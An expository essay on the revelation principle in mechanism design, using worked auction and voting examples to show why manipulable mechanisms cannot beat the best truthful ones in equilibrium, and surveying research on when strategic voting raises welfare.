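# Can manipulable mechanisms achieve higher welfare than truthful ones? The revelation principle and its conditions

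## Mechanisms, misreporting and welfare

The revelation principle is a theorem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules for group decisions when the participants know things the rule-maker does not. In auctions, elections and school assignments, people submit bids, ballots or ranked lists of schools, and a fixed rule turns these into a result. Someone who understands the rule may see that she would do better by submitting something false. Under the theorem's conditions, a designer gains nothing by tolerating this, because truthful rules can reproduce every result that rules open to lying can reach.

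In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that no procedure could supply public goods, such as clean air and national security, at a fully efficient level. People enjoy these goods whether or not they have paid for them, so each person gains by pretending to care less than she does and leaving the cost to others. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, lists this conjecture among the problems that mechanism design later made precise. Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Conitzer's *Making Decisions Based on the Preferences of Multiple Agents* describes a voter who likes candidate *a* best, then *b*, then *c*. If *a* has no chance of winning, she may do better to rank *b* first.

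### Two bidders and one item

We can define the terms using a small auction. Ana and Ben both want an item that a seller will give to one of them. Each has a value for the item, which is the most they would pay for it. The two values are drawn independently at random between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. Ana and Ben each know their own value but not the other's, and the seller knows neither. All three know how the values are drawn.

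A player's *type* is her private information, usually how much she values each possible outcome. Ana's type is just her value. The *prior* is the probability distribution from which types are drawn, here uniform on 0 to 1 for each bidder. A type can contain much more than one number. In *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) allow it to include a person's preferences, the goods she starts with and what she can produce.

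A *mechanism* consists of the messages each player may send and the rule that turns those messages into an outcome, including any payments. Leonid Hurwicz, whose work in 1960 began the field, later asked readers to imagine each person sitting at a console with one or more dials. Together, the settings of all the dials determine what everyone produces and trades. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, quotes the passage and explains that the dials stand for purchases, bids, bargaining tactics and so on. In a sealed-bid auction, each console has a single dial, which sets the bid.

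A *strategy* is a plan that names a message for every type the player might have. "Bid 0.4" is a message, while "bid half my value" is a strategy. Ben does not know Ana's value, so he cannot predict her bid, though he may well be able to predict her strategy.

The winner's utility is her value minus the price, the loser's utility is zero, and the seller, who has no use for the item, gets the price. *Social welfare* is the sum of the players' utilities from the outcome. The price cancels in this sum, so welfare equals the winner's value and is highest when the item goes to the bidder who values it more. The larger of the two values averages 2/3 over the prior. Assigning the item by coin toss requires no messages and yields an average welfare of 1/2. Using a mechanism to find out who values the item more can therefore raise average welfare by at most 1/6 here.

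### The first-price auction and the second-price auction

Two auction formats recur throughout. In both, bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins. The winner pays her own bid in a *first-price auction* and the second-highest bid in a *second-price auction*. With two bidders, the second-highest bid is the loser's.

Suppose Ana values the item at 0.8 in a first-price auction and expects Ben to bid his true value. If she bids 0.8, she gains nothing, because she either loses or pays exactly what the item is worth to her. If she bids 0.5, she wins whenever Ben's value is below 0.5, which happens half the time, and gains 0.3 with each win, so her average gain is 0.15. She therefore does better by bidding less than her true value, and the same reasoning applies to any bidder whose value is above zero.

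Whether this does any harm depends on what the other bidder does. Suppose Ana bids half her value while Ben naively bids his full value. If her value is 0.8, she bids 0.4, and Ben wins with a value of only 0.5. Averaged over the prior, welfare falls from 2/3 to 5/8. Conitzer has cases like this in mind when he writes that strategic behaviour generally makes the overall outcome worse, because the rule then works from false inputs. But if both bid half their values, the one with the larger value still bids more and wins, so average welfare is back at 2/3. *Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, shows that theory predicts this behaviour for two such bidders, with a calculation that belongs to a later section.

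The second-price auction reaches the same welfare with honest bids. Suppose Ana again values the item at 0.8. Her bid affects whether she wins, but if she wins, Ben's bid sets the price. Raising her bid to 0.9 matters only if Ben bids between 0.8 and 0.9, in which case she wins but pays more than her value. Lowering it to 0.6 matters only if Ben bids between 0.6 and 0.8, in which case she loses an item she could have bought for less than her value. In all other cases, the change affects neither whether she wins nor what she pays. Bidding 0.8 is therefore at least as good for her as any other bid, whatever Ben does.

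William Vickrey, who proposed the format in 1961, reached the same conclusion by comparing it with an open auction in which the price climbs until only one bidder remains. In that auction a bidder should obviously stay in while the price is below her value and leave once the price passes it. Submitting a sealed second-price bid amounts to choosing in advance the price at which to leave. Li notes that stamp sellers were using second-price auctions as early as 1893.

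### Equilibrium, truthful mechanisms and manipulable ones

In the second-price auction, Ana's honest bid is best for her whatever Ben does, so she needs no opinion about him. A strategy is *dominant* if it does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the other players do, so ties are allowed. When each player has a dominant strategy and plays it, the result is a *dominant-strategy equilibrium*. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, made dominant strategies central to the study of voting.

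The first-price auction has no such equilibrium. If Ben bids 0.1, Ana with her 0.8 would like to bid a hair above 0.1, and if he bids 0.6 she would like to bid a hair above 0.6. What is best for her depends on what she expects from him. Her expectation has two parts, a belief about his type and a guess at the strategy that turns his type into a bid. Write *v* for Ana's value and *b* for her bid. Her expected utility is then

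(*v* − *b*) × (probability that Ben's strategy produces a bid below *b*),

where the probability comes from the prior on Ben's value. With an honest Ben, a value of 0.8 and a bid of 0.5, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.5, the 0.15 found above. A pair of strategies is a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium* if, for every value that Ana might have, her strategy picks a bid that maximises this expression given Ben's strategy, and Ben's strategy does the same for him given hers. In general, each player's strategy must be best on average, given her beliefs about the others' types and given their strategies. The idea of a game with uncertain types comes from John Harsanyi's work in the late 1960s.

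Every dominant-strategy equilibrium is also a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, since a strategy that is best in every case is best on average. The reverse is not true, since the equilibrium of a first-price auction is Bayes-Nash but not dominant-strategy. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that with dominant strategies, the planner needs to understand nothing about the players' psychology beyond basic self-interest. For Bayesian equilibrium, they ordinarily assume that the players and the planner all know everyone's beliefs about everyone else's type.

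A *direct mechanism* is one in which each player's only message is a report of her type, which need not be honest. It is *truthful* if reporting one's true type is an equilibrium, and the kind of equilibrium matters. The second-price auction, for example, is truthful in dominant strategies. Other authors call this strong version "strategy-proof" or "straightforward" and use "incentive-compatible" for truthfulness in general.

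A mechanism is *manipulable* if some player, for some type, does better by misreporting. The first-price auction is manipulable if a bid is read as a report of the bidder's value, but this reading is a convention that someone has to supply. *Allan Gibbard*, Vlek's slides on Gibbard's paper, explains that the rules of a game do not determine which message is honest. To call the rules manipulable, one must also specify the honest message for each player and each set of preferences. For a ballot that asks for a ranking, the honest message is so obvious that nobody specifies it. A first-price auction leaves more room for choice. If the bidding form had said "enter half of what the item is worth to you", Ana and Ben could have sent exactly the same numbers without lying.

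### Why not allow lying?

A designer who cares about welfare wants the item to reach the person who values it most, whether or not the bidders are honest. The first-price auction achieves this even though every bidder understates their value. Truthfulness looks like an extra restriction on the designer's choice of rules, and such a restriction can never raise the best result available. The restriction also looks severe. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, when voters may have any preferences and there are at least three possible results, the only voting rules without chance that make honesty a dominant strategy are dictatorships, in which one voter chosen in advance always gets his way. Mechanisms that are not truthful can use any kind of message over any number of rounds, so it seems reasonable to suppose that in at least one of them the players' lies lead to better outcomes than any truthful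 mechanism could.

By the revelation principle, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism in which reporting one's true type is an equilibrium and gives the same outcome for every combination of types.

A mechanism with a dominant-strategy equilibrium has a match that is truthful in dominant strategies, and one with a Bayes-Nash equilibrium has a match in which truth-telling is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Because the outcomes agree for each combination of types, the two mechanisms give the same welfare, the same revenue for the seller, and the same value of anything else that depends only on types and outcomes. The principle does not imply that honesty raises welfare, since a bad manipulable mechanism has an equally bad truthful match. It implies that the best truthful mechanism is at least as good as the best manipulable one, so a designer who wants the highest welfare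 can consider only truthful mechanisms. For economists, the main benefit was convenience. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the usual procedure, which is to find the best direct mechanism mathematically and then translate it back into one that a real institution could run. The direct mechanism need not describe how markets or elections actually work.

### Where the principle came from

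In 1972 Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility and asked whether people would have reason to tell a mechanism the truth. The first version of the answer came a year later, in Gibbard's proof that no significant voting system without an element of chance can rule out strategic voting. Gibbard derived this from a wider theorem about game forms, which are games with the players' utilities left unspecified and are now called mechanisms. He showed that only trivial game forms give every player a dominant strategy whatever her utilities are. Replacing ballots with another kind of message therefore does not avoid the problem if one requires dominant strategies.

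Several people extended the revelation principle to Bayes-Nash equilibrium at about the same time. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) names five independent sources, including himself, and says that they built on ideas of Gibbard and Robert Aumann. Dasgupta and colleagues proved the dominant-strategy and Bayesian versions in a single paper. Myerson's own version appeared in *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem*, a 1977 working paper published in a journal in 1979.

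In 1982 Myerson extended the principle to people who have hidden choices to make as well as hidden information, such as a manager whose effort the owners cannot observe. Each person reports in confidence to a trustworthy mediator, who then recommends an action to each of them, also in confidence. People must be willing both to report honestly and to do as the mediator recommends. Any equilibrium of any institution in the model has an equivalent plan under which honesty and obedience are an equilibrium. *Optimal Coordination in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) starts from this model.

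## Choosing the right comparison for a welfare claim

A claim that a manipulable mechanism achieves higher welfare must compare it with something. The comparison might be with the same mechanism when everyone reports honestly. It might be with the mechanism's *truthful counterpart*, the direct mechanism that takes true types, applies the players' equilibrium strategies from the original mechanism, and returns the same outcome. Or it might be with the best possible truthful mechanism for the same problem.

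By the revelation principle, a manipulable mechanism in equilibrium achieves the same welfare as its truthful counterpart, so it cannot beat the best truthful mechanism. The principle implies nothing about how the same mechanism would perform if players were honest. In the first-price auction, average welfare was unchanged when both Ana and Ben underbid, and fell when only Ana did. In an election, lying can raise welfare.

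### A plurality election in which lying helps

Under *plurality*, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Suppose nine voters value three candidates as follows.

| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Welfare if elected | 4 | 6.8 | 4.7 |

If everyone votes honestly, A wins with four votes against three for B and two for C, and welfare is 4. If C's two supporters vote for B instead, B wins by five votes to four, and welfare rises to 6.8. No single voter can then gain by changing her vote. An A supporter cannot make A win, B's supporters already have their favourite, and a C supporter who goes back to C only creates a tie between A and B.

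Lying therefore raises welfare by 2.8 compared with honest plurality. Suppose these votes belong to an equilibrium in which anyone with the values 0, 0.9 and 1 votes for B. In the truthful counterpart, voters report their values, and the rule converts each report of 0, 0.9 and 1 into a vote for B. B wins and welfare is again 6.8, so lying has no advantage over this counterpart. The best truthful mechanism does at least as well as the counterpart on average over the prior, though it may do worse for some sets of voters.

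*Instant-runoff voting*, a more familiar rule, also elects B from honest ballots. Voters rank the candidates. The candidate with the fewest first places drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots passes to the next remaining candidate on it. This repeats until one candidate is left. Here C drops out, both of C's ballots pass to B, and B beats A by five to four. A plurality ballot records only one choice, so C's supporters could express their second choice only by lying.

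No single voter in this election gains by misreporting their ranking under instant runoff. C's supporters cannot keep C from being eliminated. One of A's supporters might put C first to try to eliminate B, but each candidate would then have three first places, and B or C would win no matter who was eliminated.

The rule is manipulable in other elections, however. Suppose four voters rank the candidates A, B, C, two rank them B, A, C, and three rank them C, B, A. With honest ballots, B drops out and A beats C by six to three. If one of C's supporters puts B first, C drops out instead and B beats A by five to four, a result she prefers. The lecture notes *Mechanism Design* describe the same manoeuvre in another election. Green-Armytage (2013) simulated eight voting rules in *Strategic Voting and Nomination* and found instant runoff the least vulnerable to strategic voting. Plurality was the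 most vulnerable to "compromising", the tactic C's supporter used in the nine-voter election.

### Does strategic voting usually raise welfare?

In *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, Kavner and Xia (2021) studied plurality elections in which voters can revise their votes, as they might after seeing a poll. Everyone starts with an honest vote. One voter at a time then switches to whatever is best for her given the current votes, until nobody wants to switch. Each voter gets a fixed utility from her first choice winning, a smaller one from her second choice, and so on. Kavner and Xia compared the honest winner with the worst winner that this process can reach.

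In the worst case, the loss grows in proportion to the number of voters. Their construction gives the following election with 98 voters and utilities of 2, 1 and 0:

- 33 voters rank the candidates A, C, B;
- 33 rank them B, A, C;
- 15 rank them C, A, B;
- 17 rank them C, B, A.

A and B tie with 33 honest votes each, and A wins the tie-break. C's supporters then switch one at a time, alternately to B and to A, because each switch changes the winner to the one the switching voter prefers. B ends up winning by 49 votes to 48, with one vote left for C. The switching elects the candidate whom a majority prefers, but the result doesn't depend on how strongly each voter prefers one to the other. Welfare falls from 114 to 83 because most of those who prefer A rank B two places lower, while everyone who prefers B ranks A only one place lower.

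The average case is more favourable. Kavner and Xia proved that the switching raises expected welfare if every ranking is equally likely for every voter, an assumption called *impartial culture*. Almost all of the gain comes from elections in which two candidates are nearly tied. Supporters of the other candidates then decide between these two, and on average the majority's choice has the higher welfare. As the number of voters *n* grows, the probability of such a tie falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, but the gain from resolving one grows in proportion to √*n*. The expected gain in total welfare therefore settles at a roughly constant size, and the gain per voter shrinks towards zero. They also simulated elections with four candidates and 100 to 1,000 voters, drawing 10 million sets of rankings for each size. Strategic voting raised welfare on average, but the effect stayed close to zero because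 in many elections nobody wanted to switch.

The gain also depends on the distribution of preferences. Kavner and Xia (2024), in *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, call impartial culture implausible and examine other electorates. Each voter ranks the candidates A, B, C with probability *p* and B, C, A with the same probability. Otherwise she puts C first and is equally likely to put A or B second. In large electorates with an even number of voters, switching lowers expected welfare if *p* is above 0.4 and raises it if *p* is below 0.4. With an odd number, it raises welfare throughout the range they study, from 1/3 to 1/2. Because the sign of the effect can depend on whether the number of voters is even or odd, the result is weak support for any general claim about elections.

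The most favourable results for strategic voting come from Aki Lehtinen's simulations. In *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, Lehtinen (2008) simulated 2,000 elections for each combination of assumptions, with 2,001 voters and three candidates. Voters receive noisy signals of each candidate's support and vote to maximise their expected utility. The outcome measure is *utilitarian efficiency*, the percentage of elections won by the candidate with the largest sum of utilities. Under plurality, strategic voting raises utilitarian efficiency from about 35% to as much as 95%, according to a review of this work in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka, 2022).

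The improvement is greatest when many voters strongly like the same second choice. Under plurality with honest voting, this support doesn't count, and when first places are spread evenly, that candidate wins only about a third of the time. Strategic voters more readily abandon their favourite for a second choice they like almost as much, so the widely liked candidate gains many votes and loses few. Lehtinen calls this *counterbalancing*. Efficiency under plurality became very high once voters had information about how strongly others felt and stopped switching to a second choice they barely preferred to their last.

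*The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* (Lehtinen 2007) reports a similar effect with 201 voters under the Borda rule, which with three candidates gives two points for a first place and one for a second. With the setting Lehtinen considers most realistic, 10 to 12 per cent of voters voted strategically, and efficiency rose. But strategic voting lowered the chance of electing a candidate who would beat every other one head to head. A researcher who judged elections by that standard would reach the opposite conclusion, but a claim about social welfare should be judged by the sum of utilities.

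*The Welfare Consequences of Strategic Voting in Two Commonly Used Parliamentary Agendas* (Lehtinen, 2007) gives a three-voter example of where such gains can come from. A committee votes on proposal *x* against *y*, and then on the winner against *z*. Two members value *y* at 1, *x* at 0.9 and *z* at 0, and the third values *x* at 1, *z* at 0.9 and *y* at 0. If all vote honestly, *y* wins both votes and total welfare is 2. Now suppose everyone thinks *x* would beat *z* with probability 0.9 and *y* would beat *z* with probability 0.7. For the first two members, backing *x* is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, against 0.7 for backing *y*. They vote for *x*, it wins both votes, and total welfare is 2.8. These two members each get 0.1 less than under honest voting because they underestimated *y*'s chance of beating *z*. Had they known everyone's preferences, they would have voted honestly.

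In Lehtinen's simulations, too, voters do not take one another's strategic voting into account, so their behaviour need not be an equilibrium. The revelation principle concerns equilibria, so it does not apply directly to such results, which depend on how well players manipulate.

Ianovski and colleagues found less favourable results when they tested 15 rules that award points by rank, using three measures of welfare. In their tests, one well-informed voter cast her best strategic vote while everyone else voted honestly. This lowered welfare under most rules. Plurality was one of the few rules that consistently gained, but it still ranked last after the gain. A rule can therefore improve a great deal on its own honest results and still be a poor choice.

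Welfare also depends on who votes strategically. Ianovski and colleagues describe a model by Chen and Yang of open primaries, in which supporters of one party may vote on the other party's candidate. In the model, welfare is lowest when only these outsiders vote strategically and highest when everyone does. Lehtinen warns that in parliamentary votes the benefit of strategic voting may shrink or become a loss if only some kinds of voter are strategic.

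Conitzer's view that strategic behaviour generally makes outcomes worse is therefore too broad for plurality, though it fits most of the rules that Ianovski and colleagues tested. Conitzer and Walsh give more specific reasons for concern in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. Voters may desert a popular candidate merely because they expect others to do so. In the nine-voter election, B's three supporters could have moved to C instead of C's two moving to B. C would then have won with a welfare of 4.7, and again no single voter could have gained by changing her vote. Manipulation also hides how popular the deserted candidate was and gives well-informed voters more influence than others.

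Finally, Conitzer and Walsh point out that working out how to manipulate takes effort that people could have spent on something else. If we calculate welfare from outcomes alone, we omit this effort, and the manipulable mechanism ties with its truthful counterpart. If we include it, the truthful counterpart achieves higher welfare because it produces the same outcomes without the effort.

### Honest ballots as a benchmark

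Even where strategic voting lowers welfare, a designer may have had no way to obtain the honest result. By the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, when voters may have any ranking of three or more candidates, only dictatorships make honesty a dominant strategy. The theorem covers rules that use no chance and under which every candidate wins on some set of ballots. Without the second condition, a rule could ignore all but two candidates and hold a majority vote between them, which nobody can manipulate.

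The proof in *Mechanism Design* begins with the case of two voters. It first establishes two facts about any voting rule that nobody can manipulate and under which every candidate can win. First, a candidate cannot win if both voters rank the same other candidate higher. Second, a winner still wins after the voters rearrange their ballots, as long as neither voter moves a candidate from below the winner to above.

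Suppose Ana ranks A first and B second, while Ben ranks B first and A second. By the first fact, A or B must win. Suppose A wins, and let Ben move A to the bottom of his ballot. B cannot win now, or Ben would have gained by submitting this ballot when his true ranking was the original one. None of the remaining candidates can win either, because both voters rank B above them. So A wins even though Ben ranks A last, and by the second fact A wins whenever Ana puts A first. With at least three candidates, repeating the argument for other pairs shows that Ana always gets her first choice. If B had won at the start, Ben would have been the dictator. The result extends to any number of voters by induction.

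Together with the revelation principle, the theorem implies that no mechanism can guarantee, in dominant strategies, the election of whichever candidate an instant runoff would choose from honest rankings. If a mechanism could, its truthful counterpart would be instant-runoff voting with honesty as a dominant strategy, which the theorem excludes. Often, therefore, no mechanism can achieve in dominant strategies the welfare that a voting rule would produce on honest ballots. Whether some mechanism can achieve it in Bayes-Nash equilibrium depends on the prior.

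Allowing randomised rules gives the designer only a little more choice. Conitzer and Walsh cite a 1977 result by Gibbard showing that every randomised rule with honesty as a dominant strategy is a lottery over rules in which at most one voter's ballot counts and rules in which at most two candidates can win. In the nine-voter election, letting a randomly chosen voter decide gives an expected welfare of about 5.1, and a majority vote between two randomly chosen candidates gives 6.1, compared with 6.8 under strategic plurality. This is consistent with the revelation principle. Voting for B was not a dominant strategy for C's supporters, so the principle guarantees only a counterpart that is truthful in the Bayes-Nash sense.

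A designer who knows more about the voters can do better. Suppose the candidates stand on a line from left to right in the order A, B, C, and all nine voters have *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each prefers candidates nearer her favourite to those further away on the same side. The designer can then order the voters by their favourites and elect the middle voter's favourite. Conitzer and Walsh note that honesty is a dominant strategy under this rule. The fifth voter in the order favours B, so honest reports elect B and welfare is 6.8. Honesty is guaranteed to be dominant only if preferences really are single-peaked, and a designer cannot secure this guarantee by rejecting ballots that do not fit the line, since that would only force some voters to lie.

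## Turning a manipulable mechanism into a truthful one

In the nine-voter election, C's two supporters voted for B, and a rule that made this switch for them elected B when everyone reported honestly. The same idea works for any equilibrium of any mechanism, under conditions that become clear in the proof. The construction has three steps.

1. Find an equilibrium of the old mechanism, which gives a strategy for each player.
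2. Ask each player to report her type in private, and look up the message that her strategy prescribes for the type she reports.
3. Apply the old mechanism's rule to these messages and carry out the result, including any payments.

If *s* is the equilibrium strategies and *g* is the old rule, the new rule is *h*(*t*) = *g*(*s*(*t*)) for every combination of types *t*. This also covers mechanisms with several rounds, because a message can be a whole plan of action. In an auction with a rising price, the plan might be "stay in until the price reaches 0.8", and the designer can follow it for the bidder.

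Conitzer (2006), in *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*, describes the new mechanism as playing the old one for the players. It works like a broker who asks Ana what the item is worth to her and then bids as she would have bid at that value. If her value is 0.8, she has no reason to tell him 0.6, because he would then place the bid that suits a value of 0.6.

### Proof that honesty is an equilibrium

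Suppose there are two players, Ana and Ben. With more players, Ben stands for everyone except Ana. Ana's utility in the old mechanism is *U*(*m*, *n*; *t*) when she sends message *m*, Ben sends message *n* and her type is *t*. Payments are part of the outcome, so *U* includes them. In equilibrium, Ana sends *A*(*t*) when her type is *t*, and Ben sends *B*(*w*) when his type is *w*.

If Ana reports *r* and Ben reports *q* in the counterpart, the designer applies the old rule to *A*(*r*) and *B*(*q*). Ana's utility is *U*(*A*(*r*), *B*(*q*); *t*). The *t* stays the same whatever she reports, because a lie can change the outcome but not her preferences.

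Suppose first that *A* and *B* are dominant strategies.

1. Since *A* is dominant, *U*(*A*(*t*), *n*; *t*) ≥ *U*(*m*, *n*; *t*) for every message *m* that Ana could send and every message *n* that Ben could send.
2. This includes the case where *m* is *A*(*t*′), the message Ana would send if she had some other type *t*′, and *n* is *B*(*q*). So *U*(*A*(*t*), *B*(*q*); *t*) ≥ *U*(*A*(*t*′), *B*(*q*); *t*).
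3. The left side is Ana's utility in the counterpart if she reports *t* honestly. The right side is her utility if she reports *t*′.

Honesty is therefore at least as good for Ana as any lie, whatever Ben reports. This holds even if Ben lies and the designer uses a message meant for a type Ben does not have, because *A*(*t*) was Ana's best message against everything Ben could send. The same argument with the names exchanged shows that honesty is dominant for Ben.

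Now suppose that *A* and *B* form only a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. E denotes the average over Ben's possible types *w*, using the beliefs Ana holds when her type is *t*.

1. Since *A* is a best response to *B*, E[*U*(*A*(*t*), *B*(*w*); *t*)] ≥ E[*U*(*m*, *B*(*w*); *t*)] for every message *m* that Ana could send.
2. This includes the case where *m* is *A*(*t*′), so E[*U*(*A*(*t*), *B*(*w*); *t*)] ≥ E[*U*(*A*(*t*′), *B*(*w*); *t*)].
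3. If Ben is honest, he reports *w* and the designer uses *B*(*w*). The left side is then Ana's expected utility in the counterpart if she reports honestly, and the right side is her expected utility if she reports *t*′.

This step of the proof depends on Ben being honest. If he lied, the designer would use his messages with different frequencies from those that made *A* the best strategy, and Ana might then gain by lying too. Each of them does best by being honest if the other is honest, which is all a Bayes-Nash equilibrium requires.

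Both proofs rely on the counterpart giving Ana fewer choices. She could send any message in the old mechanism, but in the counterpart she can only bring about the messages that one of her possible types sends in equilibrium. Her best message in the old mechanism is among these, so it remains her best choice.

Restricting the available messages can even strengthen the equilibrium. In an *ex-post equilibrium*, each player's strategy is best whatever types the others have, as long as the others play their equilibrium strategies. Cai shows in *Topics in Algorithmic Game Theory* that the direct mechanism built from such an equilibrium is truthful in dominant strategies. In that mechanism, any report Ben makes, true or false, leads to a message that his strategy prescribes for some type, and Ana's strategy was already best against all of those messages.

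*Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) adds two points about auctions. First, bidders who can walk away must expect at least as much utility from taking part as from staying out. The truthful counterpart meets this requirement whenever the original auction did, because each type expects the same utility in both. Second, the Bayes-Nash argument still holds if Ana's value depends on what Ben knows. For example, she might want a painting less if she learned that Ben has reason to think it is a copy. Her utility then depends on *w* as well as *t*, but the averages on both sides are already taken over *w*.

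### The first-price auction in full

Ana's and Ben's values are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose Ben bids half his value, so that he never bids more than 1/2. If Ana bids *b*, she wins when Ben's value is below 2*b*, which happens with probability 2*b* for any bid up to 1/2. With a value of *v*, her expected utility is

2*b*(*v* − *b*) = 2*vb* − 2*b*².

The derivative with respect to *b* is 2*v* − 4*b*. It is positive for bids below *v*/2 and negative for bids above, so Ana's best bid is *v*/2. Bidding more than 1/2 would only raise the price she pays, since a bid of 1/2 already wins. Bidding half one's value is therefore the best reply to an opponent who does the same, so the two strategies form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

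If Ben bid some other fraction *k* of his value, Ana's bid would win with probability *b*/*k*, and her expected utility would be *b*(*v* − *b*)/*k*. This is still highest at *b* = *v*/2, as long as *v*/2 is no larger than *k*, which is why the fraction is one half. If Ben bid honestly, Ana, whose value is 0.8, would still do best to bid 0.4. That gives her 0.16 on average, slightly more than the 0.15 from a bid of 0.5. Ben's best reply is also to bid half his value, so he would not stay honest.

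To build the truthful counterpart, the designer asks bidders for their values, halves them, and runs the first-price auction on the results. Under this new rule, the highest report wins and the winner pays half of what she reported. Here is how Ana fares with a value of 0.8 if Ben reports honestly.

| Ana's report | Bid entered for her | Chance of winning | Gain if she wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
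| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Without its first column, the table would describe the old auction. If Ana keeps shading out of habit and reports 0.4, the designer halves it again and enters a bid of 0.2, which is too low for her value.

In general, a report of *r* beats Ben with probability *r* and costs *r*/2 if it wins. Ana's expected utility is

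*r*(*v* − *r*/2) = *vr* − *r*²/2,

which is the first-price formula with *r*/2 in place of *b*. Its derivative is *v* − *r*, so the best report is *r* = *v*.

The two auctions compare as follows when Ana's value is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.5, and on average over the prior.

| | First-price auction | Truthful counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben submit | 0.4 and 0.25 | 0.8 and 0.5 |
| Winner | Ana | Ana |
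| Price | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average price | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average utility of each bidder | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Average welfare | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The two auctions differ only in the numbers submitted, and welfare in both equals the larger of the two values. The chance that both values are below *x* is *x*², so the larger one has density 2*x*. Its average is the integral of 2*x*² from 0 to 1, or 2/3. Feng and Hartline (2018), in *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design (Prior-independent Auctions for Budgeted Agents)*, also give 2/3 as the highest expected welfare for two such bidders.

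The counterpart differs from the second-price auction, in which Ana would pay 0.5 here. The average price is 1/3 in both. This follows from the revenue-equivalence theorem in Myerson's auction paper, under which two auctions earn the seller the same on average if they always give the item to the same bidder and leave each bidder's lowest type equally well off. But honesty is a dominant strategy only in the second-price auction. If Ana knew that Ben would report 0.2 in the counterpart, she would report slightly more than 0.2 and pay about 0.1.

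Charging the winner half her report is right only for two bidders with uniform values. Jackson and colleagues give the equilibrium for *n* bidders, in which each bids (*n* − 1)/*n* of her value, so with ten bidders the winner in the counterpart pays 90 per cent of her report. If the designer kept charging half after a third bidder joined, a report of *r* would beat two honest rivals with probability *r*², and Ana's expected utility would be *r*²(*v* − *r*/2), which is highest at *r* = 4*v*/3. With a value of 0.6 she would report 0.8, so the mechanism would still be direct but no longer truthful.

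### Bad equilibria have bad counterparts

In the first-price auction, the item always goes to the person who values it most, so no welfare is lost. *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle* (badger, 2014), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example where the equilibrium does lose welfare. Jack and Jill share a house and are deciding whether to paint a room, which would cost $300. Each has a private value for the painted room, uniformly distributed between $0 and $300. Each writes down a bid, and they paint if the bids total at least $300. Each then pays their bid minus half of any excess over $300. For example, bids of $220 from Jack and $120 from Jill exceed the cost by $40, so he pays $200 and she pays $100.

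In one equilibrium, each bids $25 plus two-thirds of their value, so the bids total at least $300 exactly when the values total at least $375. Each person pays $150 plus half the amount by which their bid exceeds the other's, which is a third of the amount by which their value exceeds the other's. In the counterpart, therefore, the painting goes ahead if the reported values total at least $375. If so, each pays $150, and the one who reported more also gives the other a third of the difference.

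To check that Jack will be honest, suppose his value is *v*, he reports *r*, and Jill reports honestly. Reports below $75 never lead to painting. Above that level, the derivative of his expected utility with respect to *r* is (*v* − *r*)/300, so he gains by moving his report towards his true value, whether it is too high or too low.

Now suppose both value the painted room at $180. Painting is worth $360 to them together and costs $300, so they should paint. In the old mechanism each bids $145, and the $290 total is too low for the room to be painted. In the counterpart both report $180, but the total falls short of the required $375, so the room again goes unpainted. Honest bids under the old rule would have got the room painted, but they were not an equilibrium. The counterpart reproduces the outcome of the players' equilibrium bids, even when that outcome is inefficient.

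A mechanism with several equilibria has a truthful counterpart for each one. Conitzer describes a first-price auction in which two bidders may bid only 1 or 2, a coin toss settles ties, and each bidder values the item at 2 or 2.5 with equal probability. In one equilibrium, both always bid 1. Its counterpart ignores the reports, gives the item to a random bidder and charges the winner 1, for an average welfare of 2.25. In another equilibrium, a bidder with a value of 2 bids 1 and a bidder with a value of 2.5 bids 2. Its counterpart gives the item to whoever reports the higher value, tossing a coin if the reports are equal, and charges the winner 1 for a report of 2 and 2 for a report of 2.5. Average welfare is then 2.375. A designer who wants high welfare therefore has to choose between the truthful counterparts.

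### Welfare, revenue and other objectives

The proof doesn't use the designer's objective, so the two mechanisms match not only in welfare and revenue but also on any other score that depends only on types and outcomes, such as the utility of the worst-off player or the chance that the item goes to the bidder who values it most. They match in the worst case as well as on average, because their outcomes agree for every combination of types.

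The revelation principle does not settle the comparison when the designer's objective depends on something besides types and outcomes. For example, she may want players to reveal as little as possible, and the truthful counterpart does worse at this if the original messages revealed less than a player's full type. She may also want players to spend less effort working out their strategies, and the truthful counterpart usually does better at this.

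When players choose their messages at random, the designer has to randomise for them. For example, suppose two bidders in a first-price auction each have a value of 0 or 1 with equal probability. A bidder with a value of 0 bids 0. A bidder with a value of 1 cannot always make the same bid, because a rival with the same value would bid slightly more. In equilibrium she draws her bid at random from the range between 0 and 1/2, and the probability that it is at most *b* is *b*/(1 − *b*). Every bid in this range gives her an expected utility of 1/2, so she is indifferent among them.

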